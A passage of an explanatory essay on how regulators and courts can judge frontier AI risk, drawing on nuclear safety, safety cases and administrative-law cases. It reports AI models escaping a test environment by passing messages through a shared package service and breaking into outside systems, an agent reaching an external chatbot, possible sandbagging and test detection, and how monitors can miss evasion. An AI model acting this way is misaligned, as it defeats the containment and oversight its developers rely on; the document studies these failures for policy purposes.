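The final *Reactor Safety Study*, published in October 1975, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and predicted that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. For 100 reactors, it put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at about one in a million per year, roughly the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. Supporters of nuclear power quoted this comparison widely.

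The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation, later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 Lewis's group reported that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. The group criticised the thin data and some of the statistics. It also said that nobody can prove a set of trees includes every possible accident, and that how operators would behave in an emergency was very hard to quantify. The study's summary, which most people read instead of the technical volumes, was a poor guide to its contents. But the group admired the method and wanted the commission to use it more. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable.

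Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no detectable health effects among people living nearby.

The accident was good reason to suspect, though not proof, that the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was too low. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years, and if the estimate was right, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 2.5 percent. But one meltdown is weak evidence of how much higher the true rate was. The 95 percent interval runs from about 1 in 20,000, the study's own estimate, to 1 in 90. The accident also did not test the study's estimates of how many people a large release of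 radiation would kill.

The accident supported one finding by Rasmussen's team, that a meltdown was more likely to start with a small leak or human error than with the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. The trees were more useful for finding weak points than for adding up the total risk.

### Why failing a test proves less than passing it

AI regulators have nothing like the records of valve failures that Rasmussen used. Their main evidence comes from tests of what a model can do, which are much better at proving that an ability exists than that it is absent. If a model breaks into a test network once, it has the ability to do so. By the rule of three, a model that fails 300 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 1 percent, which is enough for an attacker who keeps trying. Even this limit applies only to the prompts, tools and time that the testers used.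 Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use.

For years, testers could often rule out a dangerous ability by showing that a model failed at an easier task. A model that could not write a short working program, for example, was not going to design a new cyberweapon. Developers can use this argument less and less because their models now pass so many of the easier tests.

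METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new, harder tasks of 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

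Outside testers may also need the developer's help to interpret a low score. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR's finding therefore depended partly on what OpenAI told it.

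Regulators who can't get an answer from tests may turn to forecasts, but forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median for "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38 percent. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. A regulator whose threshold for acting was 1 percent would act on the specialists' figure but not on the superforecasters'. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that still won't show which group was right, because the specialists will have given that outcome a 97 percent chance and the superforecasters 99.6 percent, and the difference is too small to favour either.

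Forecasts are more useful when they come with reasons that someone can check. For example, if two forecasters disagree about whether power companies will repair their software before attackers can exploit it, the regulator can measure how fast the companies repair it.

### How a safety case can fail

If a developer can't show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, it may still be able to argue that something would stop the model from causing harm. A *safety case* sets out this argument in writing. It starts with a claim about a particular use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

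A safety case for releasing a model that can attack computer networks might contain these steps:

| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help with attacks | It refused 10,000 hostile requests | Attackers find wording that nobody tried |
| A filter catches requests that the model wrongly accepts | The filter blocked known attacks | The wording that fools the model also fools the filter |
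| Staff notice misuse and close the account | Drills and past cases | The attack takes minutes and the staff take hours |
| There is no other way to cause serious harm | A list of hazards that experts reviewed | The list is incomplete, for example because it ignores theft of the weights |

Tests provide evidence for the first three claims. The fourth depends on whether anyone thought of the right danger, which is the completeness problem that Lewis's group raised about reactors.

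A badly made safety case can also create false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

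OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to AI. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The paper called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

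On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the protections the company uses. A model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move. OpenAI relies on four kinds of protection:

- **Alignment** is training the model to behave as its developer intends.
- **Containment** limits the files, tools and networks that the model can reach.
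- **Blocking safeguards** stop dangerous requests and actions.
- **Monitoring** looks for unusual behaviour so that staff can step in.

If one protection fails, the others should prevent or limit the harm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. At that stage it depends mainly on containment and monitoring.

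The escape from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 shows how several protections can fail together. The models wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages, which let agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchange messages. They also reached the internet through the same service and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models got past both the separation between agents and the barrier to the internet through a single service, much as the failure of a shared power supply could disable two safety systems in a reactor.

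In a second, smaller breach on 20 September, an agent working on a training task exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

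A regulator could easily check the 35-second claim by ordering a stop and timing it. It would be much harder to check whether the monitoring would detect a model that was trying to avoid detection. The September breach shows the monitoring works at least some of the time, but OpenAI's logs may not show how many breaches the monitoring has missed. The regulator could plant test breaches and count how many are detected, though a future model might use a method the testers had not thought of.

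OpenAI will also sometimes hold back a model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that safety concerns led the company to decide in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. That probably cost OpenAI sales, so its safety standard does affect what it releases. But OpenAI set the standard and could lower it for the next model.

Independent reviewers can make a safety case more credible if they see the evidence behind it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside groups, including METR, would assess the company's models and monitoring from the inside, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Readers may still have to trust the reviewers' conclusions without seeing the evidence. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it could publish its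 main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the removal and Anthropic's reason for it, which was to avoid helping other developers.

### Models that change during the proceeding

A safety case describes one model at one time, and the next model may be much more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons, the length of tasks that models can do, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double five times during an 18-month proceeding. If the best models could do one-hour tasks when the regulator published its proposal, they would be able to do 32-hour tasks when it issued the rule.

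Applying the same rate to proceedings described earlier gives an idea of the range:

| Proceeding | Length | Growth in time horizon at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's freeway ban, from incident to order | 6 days | 4 percent |
| DDT hearing | 7 months | About 4 times |
| An 18-month rulemaking | 18 months | 32 times |
| Reactor cooling, from the start of the hearing to the final criteria | 23 months | About 84 times |
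| Tesla, from investigation to decision | More than 4 years | More than 10,000 times |

The last row mainly shows the uncertainty of projecting a trend over several years. But even a much slower trend would make evidence from the start of a four-year case obsolete by the end.

Researchers who have re-examined METR's data are more confident in the trend than in the exact time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by up to 10 percent, the horizons would grow by a factor of about 23 to 47 over 18 months, instead of 32.

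A model with a time horizon 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as capable, let alone 32 times as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

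The tasks also have clearer instructions than most real work, and results that a computer can score. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though the newest models came closer to the standard than those of a year earlier.

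Commentators draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff actually give to AI. Naam calculated from the trend that the best models in September should complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, but OpenAI's figure for its internal work was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relies on METR's study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz thought a simple extrapolation put AI less than a year from being able to improve itself without human researchers.

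Both could be partly right, since a model may fail at messy office work and still speed up research that involves a lot of coding. An agency worried about cyberattacks should take the 3.6-month figure seriously, because hacking is close to what METR measures. The figure is much weaker evidence about how soon a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus in a laboratory.

A regulator can prepare for rapid change by writing duties that apply to future models as well as current ones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the EU's code of practice does this. Developers that follow the code must define levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might go beyond the highest. They must also run lighter evaluations at set points, such as after using a certain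 amount of computing power. A regulator can then decide what should happen at the next level before any company's model reaches it.

### What a procedure can establish

Questions about a company's conduct are much easier to answer than questions about the chance of a catastrophe, and the answers don't go out of date when a new model comes out. A regulator with access to the company's records can establish four things:

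- **Whether the company tested the model.** Logs show which version it tested, when, how many times and with which safeguards.
- **Whether it disclosed the results.** Investigators can compare the published report with the raw data and look for missing runs.
- **Whether it kept its commitments.** If a company promised a safety review before release, there should be a dated record of one.
- **Whether its evidence supports its claims.** A developer that tested only simple prompts can't properly claim that no attacker could misuse its model.

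New laws create more commitments to check. Zhang and colleagues point out that New York, like California, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. New York gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, but California allows only 24 when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and EU law, covers models the company has released and some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. The July breach mainly involved a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A regulator could therefore ask whether the framework covered that model and, if so, whether staff had followed it.

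One objection is that these requirements only regulate paperwork. A company could run every test it promised, publish every result and still release a model that causes a disaster. A Nimrod aircraft crashed in 2006 even though the fleet had a safety case.

This objection is strongest where companies write their own commitments, as they largely do in California, and can keep them vague. Legislators could partly answer it by specifying the claims a developer must make. For example, a law could require a developer to state whether its model can break into a defined type of network, with what tools and in how many attempts. The law could also require the developer to delay release until its evidence supports the answer. Poor evidence would then keep the model off the market instead of only leading to a fine.

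Paperwork can also expose danger, as did the internal memos that revealed doubts about reactor cooling and the internal emails about the glyphosate reviews. A company that has to record its tests and explain its conclusions leaves evidence that an investigator or a court can use later. It may also find mistakes in time to correct them.

No records can show how much risk remains when a company has done everything it promised. Legislators who think the remaining risk may be too high would have to limit what companies can build or release, even without proof that a disaster is likely. They could defend such a limit as a policy choice about how much uncertainty to accept, but they could not claim that the tests had proved it necessary.

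## Writing a decision that a court will uphold

A regulator that can't establish whether a model is safe still has to choose between leaving it on sale, banning it, and usually several measures in between. A court is more likely to accept thin evidence for a mild measure than for a drastic one, so how much the regulator has to prove depends partly on the measure it chooses.

### Options between inaction and a ban

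| Measure | Example for an AI model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | The developer must run 100 longer attack tests before release | It delays release just as a short ban would |
| Conditions | The developer may sell the model but must keep a hacking filter on | The regulator has to check that the filter stays on |
| Limited release | Only approved security firms may use the model | Someone at an approved firm may pass on access |
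| Interim measure | The developer pauses sales for 30 days during an investigation | The regulator acts before it has heard the full case |
| Expiry date | A permission or restriction ends after six months | Nobody may produce new evidence in time |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off for everyone | It disrupts users and can't recall weights that are already public |

An expiry date also determines who must produce the next round of evidence. The developer must make a fresh case to keep selling after a permission expires, and the regulator must do the same to renew a restriction.

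A limited release can produce evidence while the regulator waits, since a few hundred monitored customers may reveal faults that testers missed. But the regulator would choose trustworthy customers, so their good behaviour would be weak evidence of what attackers might do with the model.

The European Commission has been able to use most of these measures against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the powers apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also accept a provider's promises and make them binding. It can demand steps to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious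 and substantiated concern". The Act sets no separate threshold for withdrawal, but EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would probably need at least as much evidence to demand one.

On 12 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use them. It did so in a confidential letter to the company and published no findings. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users of both models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

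The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from certain countries, yet covered nearly all foreigners and identified no military-intelligence use. It is also unclear whether a company "exports" a model by answering a foreigner's prompts, since the user never receives the weights or the source code. The department might reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. A senior official, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

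The department then eased the controls to allow release to certain trusted partners, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department withdrew the controls at the end of June after a review with Anthropic (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards can justify a short pause, but outsiders could not tell whether the danger had been serious or what had changed by the end of the month. Courts would have had trouble telling too, because the export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary judicial review described below.

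### The bill on shutdown orders

The U.S. Congress is considering a more explicit power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the House on 23 July by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

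DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

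The last two could let DHS act long before anyone gets hurt. But alarming test results would not be enough for an emergency order, because the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill may not cover the OpenAI breach that prompted it, because the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. DHS could argue that the test ended once the model entered another company's computers, but it would still have to show that an unreleased model counts as one the company offers to customers.

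The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would automatically fail. The company could also seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. If it defied the order, it could face penalties of up to $20 million a day after a hearing, though *Jarkesy* might give it grounds to demand a jury.

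This sequence protects the public during an emergency, but it could leave the court with little to review. The bill requires DHS to report its determination to Congress, but not to give the company written reasons with the order. If DHS then said nothing during the five days, the court might have only a brief order written in the first hours of a crisis. Requiring DHS to provide a short statement of the evidence within a week would fix this without slowing the shutdown.

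As of 30 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but President Trump had already threatened to veto their legislation, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

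### What an American court checks

Federal judges normally use one of two tests to review an agency's factual and policy judgements. They apply the *substantial evidence* test to decisions made after a formal hearing, and to rules when a statute requires it. To pass, the agency needs enough relevant evidence that a reasonable person might accept its conclusion. The *arbitrary and capricious* test applies to most other rules and orders. It requires the agency to have examined the relevant data, considered the important aspects of the problem and given an explanation that fits the evidence.

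The second test is supposed to be more lenient. Davis, in *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law*, doubted that it made much difference in disputes about health risks, since a conclusion without adequate evidence is also likely to be arbitrary. Under either test, it doesn't matter whether the judge would have made the same decision. Judges assess the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot rescue a weak decision with better reasons in court.

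An early asbestos case shows how judges handle questions that the evidence can't answer. In 1972 OSHA set a limit of two asbestos fibres per millilitre of workplace air but let employers stay at five for four years. Unions objected to the delay. One expert expected it to cause no significant increase in lung disease, while another thought no limit above two fibres could be justified. In *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), the D.C. Circuit said it could not look for substantial evidence of a fact that nobody could yet establish. It treated OSHA's choice as partly a policy judgement and asked whether the agency had identified the considerations behind it. The court upheld most of the standard but told OSHA to reconsider giving every industry the same four years.

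An agency can't satisfy either test by asking a chatbot. In *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Cary Coglianese describes how ChatGPT confidently recommended cutting the national ozone limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. An official who relied on that answer alone would lose in court, because the agency must itself review the health evidence and compare the alternatives. Coglianese sees no legal problem with using AI to sort comments, or even to help make decisions if the agency can show that the tool works reliably for that purpose. This is hard to show for a one-off policy question because there is no series of past answers to check.

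### State Farm and the option an agency ignored

In 1977 the US government required new cars to protect people automatically in a crash, with either airbags or seatbelts that fastened themselves. It estimated that this would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The road safety agency, NHTSA, expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars. But by 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99 percent, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. NHTSA concluded that the rule might save few lives for its cost of about $1 billion. It repealed the rule, and insurance companies sued.

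In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously found NHTSA's repeal of its passive-restraint rule arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags instead. The agency's doubts about detachable belts did not justify abandoning airbags, which the rule allowed and the agency still believed worked.

By five votes to four, the Court also rejected NHTSA's reasoning about the belts. An ordinary belt takes effort to put on, whereas an automatic one stays in use until somebody detaches it, so usage figures for ordinary belts might not predict usage of automatic ones. The majority accepted that agencies must often act under uncertainty, but said that an agency can't justify a decision just by mentioning "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain what the available evidence shows and why that supports its choice. The dissenters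 thought NHTSA's explanation on this point was adequate, and that a new administration could reasonably reassess the costs and benefits of an old rule.

The Court sent the matter back without ordering NHTSA to require airbags. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the government then adopted a new rule requiring automatic protection, phased in from September 1986.

Suppose an AI agency lets developers choose between a thorough test and a cheap one, and nearly all of them choose the cheap one. If the agency then repealed the testing rule because the cheap test revealed nothing, it would repeat NHTSA's mistake unless it explained why it had not required the thorough test. Courts are much less likely to intervene if an agency never makes a rule, which gives cautious officials a reason not to make one.

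### Baltimore Gas and predictions nobody can check

Less than three weeks before *State Farm*, the Supreme Court had been far more deferential to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a later stage of the dispute over nuclear waste in *Vermont Yankee*. The commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried waste would release no radiation into the environment. Nobody could check this assumption because no permanent repository had been built.

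The Court unanimously upheld the assumption. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that judges must generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". Developers' opponents and AI agencies will probably quote that phrase, but the ruling depended on how the commission had used its assumption. The commission had discussed the uncertainties openly and used the figure only to compare the environmental effects of power plants, not to approve a repository. It had also overestimated some other releases, for example by assuming that certain radioactive gases would all escape before the site was sealed.

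An AI agency could use the case to defend an estimate of how often a model's attacks on real networks would succeed, if it published the estimate's weaknesses and leaned towards caution elsewhere. The case would help much less if the agency presented a guess as a measurement.

### Corrosion Proof Fittings and the asbestos ban

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a phased ban on almost all products containing asbestos. It had ample evidence that asbestos causes cancer. The law on toxic substances, however, required the agency to have substantial evidence of an "unreasonable risk" and to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection.

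In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The EPA had compared the ban with doing nothing, but had not properly assessed the costs and benefits of less restrictive measures, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses. It also had not adequately examined the likely substitutes. Asbestos-free brakes might cause more road deaths if they worked less well, and some replacement materials were suspected of causing cancer.

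The EPA estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives over 13 years and cost $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life, which many regulators would accept. But the court looked at each product separately. Banning asbestos pipe would cost $128 million to $227 million and save about three lives, or $43 million to $76 million per life. The overall average did not show that parts of the ban were very hard to justify.

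Critics of the ruling argue that it demanded an almost impossible amount of analysis, since an agency would have to assess every lesser measure for every product. The EPA made little use of this power against existing chemicals for the next 25 years. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement, and in 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported. The statute's wording partly caused the delay, so legislators writing an AI law should be careful about requiring the least burdensome measure. Even without that requirement, an agency that wants to ban a model should explain why limited release or conditions would not work, and what people would use instead. If they would switch to a foreign model with weaker safeguards, the ban might do little good.

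### Questions of law and judgements of fact since 2024

For 40 years, under the 1984 decision *Chevron*, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's view persuasive. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and courts still defer to agencies on facts and policy.

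A dispute under the shutdown bill would involve both kinds of question:

| Question | Who has the main say |
|---|---|
| Does "structured testing" include a test that has spread to another company's computers? | The court, because this is about what the statute means |
| Did the model hide its actions from the monitoring system? | DHS, if the evidence reasonably supports its finding |
| Was a full shutdown proportionate, or would slower access have been enough? | DHS, if it considered the lesser measure and explained its choice |

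*Loper Bright* makes vague AI laws riskier for agencies. An agency could spend two years on evidence about "dangerous capabilities" and then find that a court reads the phrase more narrowly than the agency did. Legislators can reduce that risk by defining the term or by clearly telling the agency to define it.

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to put on hold an EPA plan to reduce ozone pollution blown across state borders. The EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, but lower courts soon stopped it from applying to 12 of them. The majority concluded that the EPA had probably not explained adequately whether the same pollution controls still made sense with fewer states. The EPA had said that the rest of the plan could stand if part of it fell, but the majority wanted a reason. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, replied that nobody had raised the objection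 clearly during the comment period and that the EPA's method did not seem to depend on the number of states.

An AI agency should explain in advance whether each part of a rule would still work without the others. Suppose a rule requires every developer to share reports of attacks, and a court exempts half of the developers. The agency may need to show that the other half's reports would still be useful.

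Two rulings from 2025 were more favourable to agencies. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*, companies complained that the FDA had misled them about what evidence they needed to sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the FDA had not unfairly changed its position. But the FDA had also failed to read the companies' marketing plans after calling them critical, and the Court told the lower court to reconsider whether that mistake mattered. An AI agency that asks for a safety case should read it, even if it expects to refuse permission.

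In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how detailed an environmental review must be. It distinguished such fact-dependent choices from the questions of law in *Loper Bright*. Together, the cases give agencies less freedom to interpret their powers but leave them considerable room to judge uncertain evidence if they explain their reasoning.

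### Review in the EU

EU judges also avoid replacing a regulator's scientific judgement with their own. When a decision requires complex technical assessment, they look for a *manifest error*, meaning a mistake serious enough to make the conclusion implausible. They check procedure too, including whether the regulator examined all the relevant evidence carefully, heard the company and gave adequate reasons. The antibiotics ban in the Pfizer case passed this review.

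The test is stricter than its name suggests. In *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice said judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant data, and whether it can support the conclusion.

A technical detail decided a dispute over titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The European Commission classified some powdered forms as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled, relying on an expert committee's reading of a rat study. The study was reliable only if the dose had not overloaded the rats' lungs. The committee calculated the overload using the density of individual particles, although the particles tend to clump together and take up more space. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification, finding that the committee had failed to consider a relevant factor. The Court of Justice upheld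 the annulment in 2025.

Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice *unlimited jurisdiction* over fines on providers of general-purpose models, so the judges can set a new amount themselves. If the Commission fined a developer €400 million and ordered it to withdraw a model, the court could cut the fine to €100 million or raise it, but it could only uphold or annul the withdrawal order. If it annulled the order, the Commission would have to decide again.

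### Courtroom tests for agency science

Some lawyers want American judges to examine agencies' science more closely. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal trial judges to keep unreliable expert testimony away from juries. A judge may ask whether anyone can test the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether the field accepts it.

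*Regulatory Daubert* (Raul and Dwyer, 2003) proposed that courts apply principles similar to *Daubert*'s when they review agency rules. Raul and Dwyer argued that a national rule should rest on science at least as good as the evidence in a private lawsuit. Judges would examine an agency's methods without choosing its policy, and agencies would have to disclose their assumptions and uncertainties. They openly wanted judges to defer less to agencies, and they acknowledged that two courts had already refused to apply *Daubert* to agencies.

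One objection is that agencies don't need *Daubert*, which protects jurors, who may never have read a scientific paper, from persuasive but unreliable witnesses. An agency has staff scientists and can give a weak study little weight without excluding it. Those scientists may be better than a generalist judge at weighing studies.

A *Daubert* test could also lead judges to assess studies one at a time and exclude those that are convincing only in combination. Many AI studies would be at risk of exclusion, since few tests of dangerous capabilities have a known error rate and many use methods less than a year old. Companies would use the test mainly against agencies that act, because an agency that did nothing would rarely have to defend its science.

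Raul and Dwyer's own evidence supports a narrower reform, which is to have agencies list their assumptions. Much of that evidence concerns the problem Wagner described, in which agencies present policy choices as science. A list of assumptions would help more than screening out weak studies, because an agency can also hide a policy choice behind a strong study. Courts can already demand such a list under *State Farm*.

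### A one-page decision

The following decision concerns an invented model, Alder 2, whose developer wants to sell it to the public.

> The legal question is whether the model poses a significant risk of serious harm to essential services, which under the statute include water supply. If it does, the agency may restrict it. The agency finds that, with its safeguards on, the model took control of a simulated water plant in six of 40 attempts, each lasting 24 hours (15 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 30 percent). The fastest success took five hours. The simulation ran control software that about a third of the country's plants use. The developer reported no successes in 60 two-hour attempts. According to its logs, it ran 72 but left out 12 because the simulation crashed, and in two of those the model had already reached the plant's control network. The agency accepts that the model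 rarely succeeds within two hours, but gives the study no weight on longer attacks, which the developer did not test. The agency infers that a patient attacker could probably take control of some real plants. Staff at a real plant might notice the attack, but older equipment might make it easier. The agency cannot estimate how many people would try. Because a successful attack could leave a city without safe water for days, the agency will not allow general release unless tests show a success rate below 2 percent for 24-hour attempts. This limit is a policy choice about acceptable risk, and science alone does not determine it. For 120 days, the developer may supply the model only to water companies and security firms that the agency has approved, and must report any attempted attack within 24 hours. The reports would be useful even without the limit on customers, because they would show how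 often people try to misuse the model. The agency rejects three alternatives. Unrestricted release would expose plants to the risk found above. Monitoring alone would be too slow, because the developer takes nine hours on average to close a suspicious account. A ban would stop water companies from using the model to find and repair their own weaknesses. The agency will reconsider if two independent teams complete 150 24-hour attempts without a success, if someone finds a way around the safeguards, or if the developer changes the model. The order ends after 120 days unless the agency renews it with new findings.

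The figure of 150 comes from the rule of three, since 150 attempts without a success would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 2 percent. At the current success rate of 15 percent, the model has almost no chance of passing, so the developer will have to improve its safeguards first.

A court would apply different standards to different parts of this decision. It would decide for itself whether the statute allows the agency to choose the developer's customers. It would probably accept the test results if the logs supported them. The developer could challenge the inference from a simulated plant to real ones, but the agency has admitted the uncertainty and explained in which direction it might skew the findings, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in *Baltimore Gas*.

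The 2 percent limit is more exposed to a court challenge, because the agency never explained why it chose 2 percent rather than 1 or 5. In the benzene case, Justice Stevens left this kind of choice largely to agencies, but this one should still add a sentence or two about how it weighed the harm of an attack against the benefits of release. It should also book its testers now, because if it has no new findings after 120 days, the restriction will lapse and the developer can sell Alder 2 to anyone.
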